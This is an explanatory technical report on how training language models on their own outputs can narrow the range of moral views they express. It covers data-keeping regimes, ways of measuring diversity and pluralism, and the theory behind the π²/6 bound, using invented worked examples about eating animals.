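# Keeping the range of moral views when language models train on their own outputs: old data, human data and diversity objectives

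## How training on model outputs can shrink the range of moral views

A language model is a program that, given the text so far, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It learns these probabilities from its training text and writes by drawing one token after another from them. Until recently, people wrote nearly all of that text, including the moral views in it. Developers now increasingly train models on text that other models wrote, partly on purpose and partly because the web pages they collect contain it. A view that few people hold makes up only a small share of human text. If each model expresses that view slightly less often than its training text does, and the next model trains on its output, the view's share shrinks with each generation.

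Self-training means training a model on text that it, or an earlier model in its line, produced. A generation is one round in which a model trains and then writes data for the next round. Researchers use the term model collapse when quality or variety worsens over generations, but they disagree on what counts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, annotated 28 publications and found eight definitions, some about average error and others about rare material disappearing. For moral views, the concern is value narrowing, a fall in the number of moral positions a model expresses or in the share of the rarer ones.

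### From base model to assistant

Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example of how training now works because its makers released the data for every stage. The first stage, pretraining, adjusts the model's probabilities to fit a very large body of text. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mainly from web crawls. The result is a base model, which does little besides continue text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows one completing a sentence about the US president in 2006 and then continuing with stray calendar entries and leftover website text. A base model's answers to a moral question roughly follow the mixture of continuations in its training text.

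Model-written text gets into pretraining data unlabelled, through the web. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite an estimate that generated content made up roughly 30% of the internet in 2025, a figure to treat with caution. Developers also add it deliberately. *It's All Training* (2026) reports that many frontier laboratories include text from strong models in their pretraining mix. It also describes models of up to 13 billion parameters trained entirely on SYNTH, a dataset of almost 80 billion synthetic tokens generated from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. When the team prompted a single large model with rotating instructions, its questions fell into a narrow set of phrasings and formats. They therefore varied the questions along six axes, such as complexity, user profile and language, but none of the axes covers the opinion an answer expresses.

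Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token training on a smaller set of prompts paired with good answers, which teaches the model to respond to a request instead of continuing it. People can write the answers, but models now write many of them. Olmo 3's SFT data includes synthetic examples with long reasoning traces. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the recipe, reports that the stage has 2.1 million examples. Producing synthetic data for the stages after pretraining took about 4.9 million GPU hours, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026).

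In rejection sampling, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a scoring rule or scoring model rates them, and the developers fine-tune on the best ones. The new training set then contains only the model's own answers.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers start with a model that can follow requests and ask people which of two answers they prefer. They train a reward model to predict those preferences, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher on the reward model. Lambert notes that the reward model only approximates what people want, so the process can over-optimize and needs something to restrain it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Models commonly write both answers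 in a pair. Olmo 3's recipe has about 150,000 such pairs.

People contribute less as training proceeds. They write the text used in pretraining, but from rejection sampling onward they mostly choose among the model's answers, or a model trained on their choices does this for them. If none of those answers expresses a particular moral position, choosing among them cannot restore it.

### Loss, perplexity, KL divergence and temperature

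An invented example helps explain the standard measures. Suppose 1,000 human texts discuss whether eating animals is wrong, and ten of them (1%) say it is wrong even for someone who would otherwise starve. For simplicity, the other 990 count as one common position.

*Cross-entropy loss* measures how poorly a model predicts real text, on average. It is calculated as L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token), where N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A model that spreads its probability evenly over four options has a loss of ln 4, about 1.39.

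*Perplexity* is e^L, the same quantity on another scale. It can be read as the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among, which is 4 in the four-option case.

Neither number changes much when a model loses a rare view. If we treat the choice of position as a single draw, a model that gives the starvation position its true probability of 1% has a loss of 0.056, and one that gives it 0.1% has a loss of 0.070. In a real text, that small difference is spread over hundreds of tokens, nearly all of them unrelated to the view.

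*Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how much one probability distribution differs from another: KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)). With the human shares as P and the second model's as Q, it is 0.014, which equals the gap between the two losses. If a model drops the position altogether, the divergence is infinite with the human shares as P but only 0.01 with the model's shares as P. RLHF usually includes a KL penalty of the latter form, measured against the model before RLHF, and this penalty barely increases when the model loses a 1% view.

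*Sampling temperature*, T, controls how closely the draws stick to the likeliest tokens. The model raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1, giving p^(1/T) / Σ p^(1/T). At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. Below 1, probability shifts from rare tokens to common ones. If the starvation position depended on a single token with a probability of 1%, it would come up 0.14% of the time at T = 0.7 and about once in 4.5 million draws at T = 0.3. Real positions take many tokens to express, so the effect is harder to calculate, but low temperatures still tend to make rare views rarer.

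### Three ways to compose the next training set

Suppose the model trained on the 1,000 human texts now writes 1,000 of its own. Under the replace regime, the next model trains only on the new texts. Under the accumulate regime, the new texts are added to the old ones, so the human texts stay in the set but their share keeps falling, to half after one generation and a quarter after three. Human-data anchoring keeps that share fixed. At 20%, every generation would train on 200 human texts and 800 synthetic ones.

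In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) retrained small language models over several generations. Test loss rose when new data replaced old data, and stayed level or fell when data accumulated. They consider accumulation the more realistic assumption, since Meta trained successive Llama models on 1.4, 2 and 15 trillion tokens. Schaeffer and colleagues also call it unrealistic to assume that developers discard all earlier data. These arguments are about pretraining. Post-training sets are far smaller, and developers rebuild them more freely. The Olmo 3 team, for example, made new ones for the release but kept parts of older collections. In these later stages, which most directly shape how a model answers a moral question, practice lies somewhere between replacing and accumulating data.

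*What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) describes the usual remedy as keeping some fraction of the human data and adding generated data. Anchoring requires more than accumulation because someone has to know which texts people wrote. That is fairly easy for text collected before chatbots became common, but such text reflects moral opinion at the time it was collected.

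### Drift and selection

A view can lose ground in two ways, and they call for different remedies.

Drift is change by chance. If a model copies its training data perfectly and gives the starvation position a probability of exactly 1%, a sample of 1,000 texts from it will contain ten examples on average, but could easily contain seven or thirteen. The next model trains on that sample and starts from whatever number came up. If each new sample replaces the old data, the position cannot return once a sample contains no examples of it.

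Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) show in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that an item occurring λ times in the original data has a chance of at least 1 − exp(−λ/k) of surviving k generations of replacement. For the ten texts, the risk of loss within ten generations is therefore at most 37%, and a sharper version of the bound lowers this to about 18%. With a million texts, 10,000 of them holding the rare position, the risk would stay below one half for at least about 14,000 generations. Drift is therefore slow when data are plentiful, but if the process runs long enough, only one position remains, and there is a 99% chance that the starvation position is lost.

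The chance of losing a rare view depends on how many texts address the question, which may be few even in a large collection. For example, a fine-tuning set of two million examples might include 100 about eating animals. If a model that expresses a rare position 1% of the time generated those 100, there would be a 37% chance that none of them expressed it.

Selection changes a view's share because something in the process favours other views. Low-temperature sampling does this, and a quality filter or a reward can too. The retention factor s measures the strength of selection as the fraction of a rare view's share in the training data that survives into the model's outputs in one generation. Under replacement, a view that starts with a 1% share has a share of 0.01 × s^k after k generations. With drift alone, s averages 1.

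Rejection sampling shows how a mild preference turns into a small s. Let the model write two answers to each prompt and let a scorer keep the better one. Suppose the starvation position wins one time in four when it meets the common view. Because the rare answer nearly always meets a common one, its share falls by about half, so s is roughly 0.5. After ten generations of replacement 1% has become about one in 100,000. A larger sample does nothing to prevent this, since every additional text passes through the same scorer. (A scorer that liked the position would push its share up just as steadily.)

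Vanmassenhove (2025), in *Losing our Tail, Again*, describes how machine translation systems rendered English "president" as the French masculine *président* far more often than the feminine *présidente*, and how the feminine plural *présidentes* vanished under iterative training. She attributes this to the systems favouring frequent forms. In experiments by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, replacing the training data with new model outputs each round raised test loss faster at a sampling temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0.

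Selection looks like the bigger danger to the range of moral views in large training sets, while drift seems to matter mainly in small ones. Mathematical answers can be selected for correctness, but there is no agreed check for whether eating animals is wrong, so selection depends on what raters, or the models imitating them, prefer.

### How the worry began, and what it left out

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2023) named the problem "model collapse" in *The Curse of Recursion*. They had first called it "model dementia" but changed the name after a colleague whose father had suffered from dementia objected. On the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, they acknowledged the writer Ted Chiang as a forerunner. He had compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of all the text on the web and remarked that copies of copies get worse. The peer-reviewed version, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively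 generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), appeared in *Nature* and brought the idea to a wide audience.

The researchers' central argument is that sampling loses rare events first. If a model writes M texts and an event has a probability below 1/M, the expected number of texts containing it is less than one, so in practice it drops out. They call this early collapse. In late collapse, the distribution shrinks towards a single point and bears little resemblance to the original. Their general formula allowed a share of original data in every generation, but for the mathematical results they assumed that each generation trains only on the previous generation's output, which replaces all earlier data.

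In their experiment with language models, they fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, for nine generations on Wikipedia text and its own continuations of that text. The first model, trained on real text, had a perplexity of 34. Without any original data, later generations had perplexities 20 to 28 points higher, which means they predicted text less well. When each generation got a random 10% of the original data, the increase was small. They generated the text with beam search, which keeps only the likeliest continuations. Because this is a form of selection, the experiment cannot show the effect of drift alone.

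Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that the experiment does not show collapse, if collapse means the loss of rare data. Perplexity in these runs rose and then levelled off, and later generations increasingly produced text to which the first model assigned high probability, along with some it would never have produced. The claim that rare events vanish first has stronger support from the mathematics and from simpler kinds of model than from this experiment. Schaeffer and colleagues still consider the threat to rare data real.

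None of this work measured moral positions. Shumailov and colleagues wrote in *Nature* that low-probability events often matter to marginalized groups. Jarvis and colleagues go further in a position paper, arguing that collapse removes under-represented viewpoints and favours dominant ones more with each generation. They reason from results about data in general, and acknowledge that real outcomes may be better than small experiments and theoretical models suggest.

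A model's range of moral views does not necessarily shrink along with the variety of its text, because a rare opinion need not use rare words. "It is wrong to eat an animal even if you will starve" uses only ordinary words, so a model could lose that view while its perplexity stayed low and its vocabulary stayed rich. It could also forget thousands of obscure place names and still express the full range of views about animals.

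## Measuring the range of views, as opposed to the range of wording

Researchers usually measure how varied a model's answers are by sampling several answers to the same prompt and scoring how much they differ. Some scores are based on the texts themselves, and others on the position each text takes. The two kinds of score can give very different results.

Two models each answer the question "Is it wrong to eat animals?" 16 times, always in eleven words. Model A phrases every answer differently, but all 16 mean that it is never wrong. Model B repeats one sentence, "In my own view, eating animals for food is ___ wrong", and fills the gap with "never" eight times, "rarely" five times and "usually" three times. In a survey, 50% of the public choose "never", 30% "rarely", 19% "usually" and 1% "always". The 1% hold the starvation position from the earlier example.

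### Scores that compare texts

*Self-BLEU* measures how often word sequences recur. BLEU, a score from machine translation, compares a text with one or more reference texts:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the share of the text's n-word sequences that also occur in a reference, and BP is a penalty for texts that are too short. Self-BLEU scores each answer with the other 15 as references and averages the results, so a high score means little variety. Every answer from model B has an exact copy among the others, so model B gets the maximum score of 1. If no two-word sequence occurs twice in model A's answers, p₂ is 0 and so is the score.

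*Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams* (EAD) counts how many different word sequences a set of answers contains. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, define it as

EADₙ = U / (V × (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T))

where U is the number of distinct n-word sequences, T the total number and V the size of the vocabulary. The denominator is the number of distinct items that T random draws from the vocabulary would produce, which corrects for the length of the texts. They average the score over sequences of one to five words. For texts this short and a vocabulary of 100,000, EAD is almost exactly U/T. Model B scores 0.09. If model A uses 88 different words among its 176, it scores 0.90.

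Unlike those two scores, semantic measures try to account for what the words mean. They use a sentence encoder, a separate model that turns each text into a vector so that texts with similar content have vectors pointing in similar directions. *Mean pairwise embedding distance* is 1 minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers, so it is 0 when all the vectors point the same way. The *Vendi score* puts the same similarities in a K × K matrix for K answers, divides the matrix by K, and computes exp(−Σ λ ln λ) from its eigenvalues λ. The result is an effective number of different answers, from 1 if all are identical to K if none resemble each other.

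Encoders tend to place sentences with the same topic and words close together even when the sentences disagree. Suppose the similarity is 0.6 between any two of model A's answers, and 0.9 between any two of model B's answers that differ only in the words filling the gap in a shared sentence. The average distance between answers is then 0.40 for A and 0.07 for B, and the Vendi score is 5.3 for A and 1.3 for B. Karouzos and colleagues point out that both measures use the same inputs, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

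*Contradiction scores* come from an inference classifier, a model that labels whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. For each pair of answers, researchers subtract the probability of contradiction from the probability of entailment and average over both orders. The diversity score is 1 minus the mean of these values. It is near 0 when the answers all imply one another, near 1 when they are unrelated and above 1 when they mostly contradict each other. If the pair values are 0.6 for any two of A's answers, 1 for identical answers from B and −0.8 for conflicting ones, A scores 0.4 and B scores 1.2. Of the scores that compare texts, only this one rates model B as more varied, but it doesn't show which positions are present. The classifiers learn from single sentences, so Karouzos and colleagues compare longer answers sentence by sentence, in order. Two essays that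 make the same points in a different order can therefore be scored as unrelated.

Rios-Sialer (2026) argues in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* that diversity is meaningful only relative to a stated context, because people disagree about which differences matter. For moral views, the relevant difference is the position taken. Karouzos and colleagues accept that their four scores can detect when outputs narrow but cannot identify which perspectives were lost. In their Olmo 3 models, word variety held steady or rose while embedding distance fell.

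### Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism

Measuring the range of views requires a standard for what a good range is. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) offers three such standards.

An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. A steerably pluralistic model faithfully reflects a particular perspective when asked. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a stated population does. On the question about animals, the first model would set out the competing positions in one reply, the second would argue on request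 that eating animals is always wrong, and the third would answer "never" about half the time.

A model can meet one standard and fail another. If it lists all four positions in every reply, it is fully Overton-pluralistic, but its 16 replies may be so similar that most of the text scores would rate it as collapsed. Sorensen and colleagues warn that Overton pluralism can create false balance, that steering towards broadly defined groups can produce stereotypes, and that matching a population reproduces its harmful opinions in proportion. Coverage scores measure Overton pluralism, tests under instruction measure steerable pluralism, and comparisons with survey frequencies measure distributional pluralism.

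### Distributions of stances

To estimate a model's default distribution, researchers sample free-form answers to a neutral prompt and have a judge, usually another language model, assign each one a position. This method misses any difference between answers in the same category. The judge prompt in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) offers "yes", "no", "both" and "other", so "usually wrong" and "always wrong" both count as "yes", and a model could stop giving the starvation position without any change in its scores. With one category per position, model A's 16 answers are distributed 16, 0, 0, 0 and model B's are distributed 8, 5, 3, 0. Applying the entropy formula behind the Vendi score to each model's shares gives an effective number of positions, 1 for A and 2.8 for B.

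The next step is to compare the shares with those in a survey, and Sorensen and colleagues suggest several distances for this. KL divergence, with the human shares first, is infinite for both models because neither ever answers "always". Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, and is 0.22 for A and 0.004 for B. Wasserstein distance takes the order of the answers into account, so a model that replaces "never" with "rarely" is closer to the public than one that replaces it with "always". Total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences, is 0.50 for A and about 0.01 for B. Model B scores this well even though it has lost the rarest view altogether, so a small distance doesn't show that every view has been kept.

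Population averages can also hide errors about individual groups. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two equally large groups, one in which 80% choose option A and one in which 20% do. A model that swaps the groups' answers matches the population average of 50% exactly, but its distribution for each group is off by 0.6 in total variation distance. Wu and Bodhwani also note that a concentrated distribution is correct when the population agrees, so low variety is not an error in itself.

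*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) names OpinionsQA and GlobalOpinionsQA as two widely used survey benchmarks for this kind of comparison. Survey results record the views of particular respondents at a particular time, so choosing a survey also means choosing whose views to count.

### The benchmark of Overton coverage

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, a paper for the ICLR 2026 conference, turned the Overton definition into a score:

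coverage = viewpoints that the answer represents / viewpoints in the Overton window

The OvertonScore is a model's average coverage of viewpoints over all questions. To find the viewpoints, the team recruited 1,208 participants, representative of the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and party, and gave each three of 60 questions on politics and personal values. Participants wrote down their own view, voted on statements by other participants and rated answers from eight models by how well each represented their perspective. The team grouped people who voted alike and counted a group's viewpoint as covered if the group gave the answer an average rating of at least 4 out of 5.

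A question about gun control produced six viewpoints. An answer that covered only two of them, the demand for stricter laws (61% of participants) and a mixed position (5%), would score 2/6, or 0.33. If each viewpoint were weighted by the share of participants who held it, the same answer would score 0.66.

After adjustment for differences between questions, the eight models' coverage averaged 0.39, where 1 is full coverage. Pooling the best-rated answers from all eight raised it only to 0.69. On the weighted score, seven of the eight fell below 0.52, the score a model would get by covering only the largest viewpoint on each question. The researchers suspect that ratings in large groups are noisier, which makes the threshold harder to reach. They also compared seven of the models with an earlier study of political slant and found that models people had judged more neutral tended to cover fewer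 viewpoints (r = −0.41). Seven models are too few to be sure, but models that gave bland centrist answers would produce this pattern.

The animals example shows why the score does not measure variety between answers. If people feel represented only by answers that take their own position, each one-sentence answer covers one of the four positions, so both models average 0.25. On the weighted score, model A gets 0.50 and model B only 0.38, because an answer that can represent just one position scores best when it picks the most popular one. Sorensen and colleagues also allow a set of answers to be Overton-pluralistic as a whole. Judged as sets, A's answers cover one of the four positions and B's cover three.

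A model may also mention a view only as a token gesture. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), a study of clinical decisions, therefore scores whether a model mentions a value separately from that value's share of all mentions. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) applies the same kind of coverage measure to political factions and notes that longer texts could inflate it. For *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026), researchers broke crowd answers into separate claims and checked how many of them a model covered. Coverage fell once the user had revealed a belief.

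The window itself is a more serious limit for rare moral views. The 1,208 participants answered three questions each, so about 60 people addressed each question. A view held by 1% of the public would have a 55% chance of having no supporters among them, and one or two supporters would hardly form a group. The starvation position would probably never enter the list of viewpoints, so a model could lose it without any effect on its OvertonScore. The definition by Sorensen and colleagues might also exclude it, unless it qualified on the evidence.

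### Steerability

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, measure default behaviour and steerability with the same questions. Each question describes an everyday decision with two possible actions, which represent opposing cultural values such as individualism and collectivism. To measure default behaviour, they give the model only the question. To measure steerability, they add a description of one of the values as a principle and instruct the model to follow it. A question counts as steerable only if the model favours the requested action when instructed to follow each value in turn. Otherwise, a model that always chose the individualist action would pass half of the tests. They also have the model identify which action fits a described perspective, which helps separate a model that cannot tell the perspectives apart from one that can but does not comply.

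Neither property implies the other. Model A might argue well that eating animals is always wrong if asked. In self-training, whether a view persists depends on the model's default distribution, unless developers prompt the model for the missing positions. Wu and Bodhwani add that a model can change its output when instructed without representing a group's views faithfully, because it may fall back on a stereotype of that group.

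The table below gives the scores for the two invented models. The rows for embedding distance, Vendi score and contradiction depend on the similarities assumed above. Steerability has no row because it can't be measured from default answers.

| Measure | Model A: varied wording, one position | Model B: one wording, three positions |
|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU (lower = more varied) | 0 | 1 |
| EAD | 0.90 | 0.09 |
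| Mean embedding distance | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| Vendi score (maximum 16) | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| Contradiction score | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Effective number of positions (maximum 4) | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Total variation from the survey (lower = closer) | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Overton coverage, all 16 answers together | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Overton coverage, average single answer | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The same, weighted by prevalence | 0.50 | 0.38 |

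### What can go wrong with the measurements

*Judges.* The figures in the table hold only if the judge never errs. A judge model probably learned from much the same text as the model it rates and may have narrowed in the same way, so it could mistake an unfamiliar position for the nearest common one. If the judge comes from the same line of models as the one under study, it could miss more positions as the models narrow. Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested how well Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict participants' ratings on 15 of their questions, given each participant's written view and ratings of other answers. Its average error was 0.66 points on the five-point scale, against 0.70 for averaging the participant's other ratings. The resulting ranking of models agreed well with the human one (ρ = 0.88), but the judge gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a score of 0.33 where people's ratings gave 0.23, enough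 to move it from near the bottom to near the top. They recommend using such judges for a first screening of models and human ratings for the full evaluation.

Small labeling errors matter most for rare views. Suppose a judge wrongly labels 2% of ordinary answers as "always wrong". If 1% of answers actually express that view, its measured share is about 3%, and if the view disappears, its measured share is still 2%. Checking the judge against people on a random sample would hardly help, because the sample would contain few examples of the rare view. Texts written to express that view would be a better test.

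Multiple-choice survey items supply the positions, so a model can pick one that it would never raise unprompted, but it cannot pick one that the survey's designers left out. The format can also make a view look more thoroughly lost than it is. When Dierking and colleagues trained models towards one side of a value, the models' ability to choose the other side's option when instructed declined first. Some models that no longer chose it could still argue for it in their own words, though further training weakened that ability too. Evidence from one format should therefore not replace evidence from the other, and free-form answers are closer to the text that enters later training sets.

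A model that contradicts itself may be expressing several views or may simply be unreliable. Karouzos and colleagues found that one model's answers to PRISM, a set of questions about values, contradicted each other on balance, but they could not tell which explanation applied. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, separate these explanations with a design from research on people. They had models play 150 simulated individuals and asked each one twice which colour it associated with a word. If the two answers from one individual differ as much as answers from different individuals, the population is homogeneous and the variation is noise around a shared view. Human participants were more consistent with themselves than with each other. The same design would suit moral questions, since someone who thinks eating animals is always wrong should usually say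 so again when asked a second time.

If a model expresses a view in 1% of its answers, the chance of seeing that view at least once in n answers is 1 − 0.99^n. With the 16 answers per prompt that Karouzos and colleagues used, the chance is 15%, or less if the sampling temperature makes rare answers rarer. Reaching 95% takes 299 answers to a single question, and finding none among them shows only that the share is probably below 1%. To detect a fall from 1% to 0.5%, the change after one generation with a retention factor of 0.5, researchers would need about 4,700 answers from each model for a test with the usual 5% error rate and 80% power.

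With multiple-choice items, researchers who have access to the model's probabilities can avoid repeated sampling, because they can read each option's share directly from the first token of the answer. For free-form answers, Dierking and colleagues pool ratings over many prompts that concern the same value. This requires fewer answers per prompt, but a model that always takes one side on half of the questions and the other side on the rest would look balanced. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes a study of book reviews that compared the model's outputs with equally large samples of human ones. A view held by 1% of people would usually be missing from 16 human answers too, so its absence from 16 model answers is no evidence of narrowing.

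## What theory says about keeping old data

Researchers have worked out exactly how errors add up over generations for a few simple statistical models. The best-known result is for linear regression, which is not a language model but is simple enough that readers can follow the effect of keeping old data step by step.

### Three data regimes in linear regression

Gerstgrasser and colleagues start with T real data points. Each has d input numbers, x, and one output, y = x·w* + noise, where w* is a list of d true weights and the noise is random with variance σ². The first model estimates w* by least squares, which means choosing the weights that minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual outputs. To create synthetic data, it predicts an output for each of the same T inputs and adds fresh noise of the same size. The next model fits those outputs, and so on. The test error is the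 average squared distance between a model's weights and w*. For standardized, uncorrelated inputs, this equals the model's extra prediction error on real data. The first model has a test error of

E₁ = σ²d/(T − d − 1)

With ten inputs, 111 data points and σ² = 1, E₁ is 0.1.

Under replacement, the second model is trained only on the first model's outputs, so its estimate centres on the first model's weights instead of w*. It keeps the first model's error and adds a new, independent error that is equally large on average. Because the errors are independent, their average squares add up, and the nth model has a test error of n × E₁. Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe had already proved this linear growth. In the example, the error rises from 0.1 to 10 by generation 100.

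Training each generation on more synthetic data slows the growth of the error but does not stop it. Suppose generation i trains on i × T points, all from the previous model. Averaging over i times as many points reduces the error that generation i adds to E₁/i, so the total error after n generations is E₁ × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n). The sum in parentheses grows like the logarithm of n. It reaches 5.2 at generation 100 and has no upper limit.

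Accumulation gives a different sum. Let ŵₙ be the weights of the nth model, and let ηₙ be the error that the noise in the nth batch of data would cause in a model fitted to that batch alone. Such a model would have the weights ŵₙ₋₁ + ηₙ, because the previous model wrote the batch. All batches share the same inputs, so fitting them together gives the average of the separate fits:

ŵₙ = [(w* + η₁) + (ŵ₁ + η₂) + … + (ŵₙ₋₁ + ηₙ)] / n

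All the terms before the last one add up to (n − 1) × ŵₙ₋₁, since the previous model was the average of exactly those terms. The equation therefore simplifies to

ŵₙ = ŵₙ₋₁ + ηₙ/n

The nth model moves away from its predecessor by only 1/n of the new error, which adds E₁/n² to the test error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645, so the test error stays below 1.645 × E₁ (0.16 in the example) however many generations follow.

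Accumulation does better than the growing synthetic set even though both give generation i the same number of points. All i × T points in the synthetic set carry new noise, while only T do under accumulation, and the older points keep the model near its predecessor's weights. By generation 100, real data make up 1% of the accumulated set, but the bound still holds because the early models were close to w* and the data they produced keep later models close to it.

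Simulations by Gerstgrasser and colleagues matched these formulas almost perfectly, and the three regimes ranked in the same order in their experiments with small language models. They call their version of accumulation pessimistic because nobody adds new human data or removes bad synthetic data.

### The constant π²/6 beyond linear regression

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extended the result to exponential families, a large class of probability models that includes the normal, binomial and Poisson distributions and logistic regression. Dey and Donoho point out that the last layer of a language model, which turns internal features into token probabilities, belongs to this class.

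They found that all these models behave alike when the dataset is very large. After G generations of replacement, the variance of the estimates is G times that of the first model. Under accumulation, it is 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/G² times as large, which is always less than π²/6. The same factors apply to the expected KL divergence between the true distribution and the model's. A model at any generation of accumulation is therefore as accurate as one trained on at least about 61% of the original real data, compared with 1% after 100 generations of replacement. In logistic regressions on four small public datasets, test loss rose far less over 50 generations under accumulation than under replacement.

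The proof treats the features that feed into the last layer as fixed, but a real language model learns those too, so the proof supports the idea that accumulation protects language models without proving it.

Dey and Donoho also simulated a setup that needs less compute, in which developers keep all the data but train each model on a random sample no larger than the original dataset. Over 100 generations, the variance seemed to level off somewhat above its value when each model trains on all the data, though they could not tell whether it would keep rising slowly. Schaeffer and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had yet proved a theorem for this setup.

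### How fast the data must grow if nothing old is kept

Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, asked how quickly datasets must grow to prevent collapse if each model trains only on its predecessor's outputs. They describe retraining as a random walk in which the estimate takes a step in a random direction each generation, and a larger dataset makes the step shorter.

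Their simplest case is estimating the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1. The first model learns from n real samples, and the model after it from n × c₁ synthetic ones, the next from n × c₂, and so on. The variance of the estimate is then

(1/n) × (1 + 1/c₁ + 1/c₂ + …)

If the datasets grow in proportion to the generation number t, this sum grows without limit, as in the logarithmic case above. It stays bounded if they grow as any higher power of t, even t^1.1. With datasets that grow as t², the variance stays below 2.65/n, but the 100th model needs about 9,800 times as much data as the first. Accumulating old data limits the error with much less data. The variance stays below 1.645/n, and the 100th model's training set is only 100 times the original size.

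These figures assume that the estimates are unbiased, so the walk has no preferred direction. With a bias, it keeps drifting the same way. If the bias shrinks as one over the square root of the dataset size, the datasets must grow faster than t² to prevent collapse. Xu and colleagues note that no growth schedule prevents collapse if the bias does not shrink. Selection causes this kind of bias, as with the scorer that halves a rare view's share in each generation.

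### What this means for a view with a 1% share

None of these papers models opinions. The following calculation is an illustration that applies their reasoning to the starvation position.

Suppose a share p = 1% of human texts about eating animals express this position, and the first model trains on N = 10,000 such texts. Each model expresses the position with a probability equal to the position's share in its training set, and writes another 10,000 texts without selection. The share in each batch varies by chance with a variance of p(1 − p)/N, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points.

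Under replacement, every generation adds roughly this variance again, so after 100 generations the standard deviation is ten times as large, or about 1.0 percentage points. Under accumulation, the nth batch is only 1/n of the training set, so its sampling error moves the overall share by 1/n as much. The total variance stays below (π²/6) × p(1 − p)/N, and the standard deviation after 100 generations is about 0.13 percentage points. The share stays at 1% on average in both regimes because neither favours one position over another.

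The table compares the regimes, with variances shown as multiples of the first model's. The last column gives the standard deviation of the 1% view's share, in percentage points.

| Training data | Variance at generation 10 | Variance at generation 100 | Later generations | Standard deviation of the share at generation 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest batch only (replace) | 10 | 100 | Keeps growing | 1.0 |
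| Growing set, all from the previous model | 2.9 | 5.2 | Keeps growing slowly | 0.23 |
| All data kept, random 10,000 used for training | 2.6 | 2.9 | Levels off at 2.9 | 0.17 |
| All data kept and used (accumulate) | 1.5 | 1.6 | Stays below 1.645 | 0.13 |

In the third row, chance plays a part twice in each generation, when the developers draw the training sample and when the model writes its texts. The variance still levels off, because each new batch is a smaller share of the stored data than the last. Training on a sample of all the stored data has little downside, at least for the share of a single view.

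Under replacement, the position's share averages 1% with a standard deviation of 1.0 points. Because the share cannot fall below zero, the outcomes are lopsided, and the position disappears in roughly one run in seven and reaches several percent in some of the others. Under accumulation, the standard deviation is 0.13 points, so the share would usually end up between 0.75% and 1.25%. The position could not vanish from the training data, because the original texts that express it are still there.

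Accumulation also preserves any gaps in the original data. About 61% of the variance that ever builds up comes from the first sample of human texts. If no text in that sample expressed the starvation position, which can easily happen when few texts address the question, keeping all the texts would not help. How well accumulation protects rare views therefore depends heavily on how many people's views were in the first dataset.

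### How long a rare position survives replacement

If each generation of data replaces the last without selection, a text that expresses a rare position leaves one successor in the next generation on average, but there is a 37% chance that it leaves none. The position survives as long as at least one such text's line of successors continues.

Suresh and colleagues turned this into a bound. If λ texts in the original data contain an item, its chance of surviving k generations is at least

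1 − exp(−λ × gₖ)

where g₁ = 1 and each later value is gₖ = 1 − exp(−gₖ₋₁). The value of gₖ always lies between 1/k and 3/k, and for large k it is close to 2/k. The simpler bound given earlier, 1 − exp(−λ/k), uses the lower end of that range. For rare items the bound is nearly exact, and it gives these chances of survival:

| Texts with the position in the original data | Chance of surviving 10 generations | Chance of surviving 100 generations |
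|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 86% |

As a rule of thumb, a position with at least ten texts has a 50% chance of lasting about three times as many generations as it has texts.

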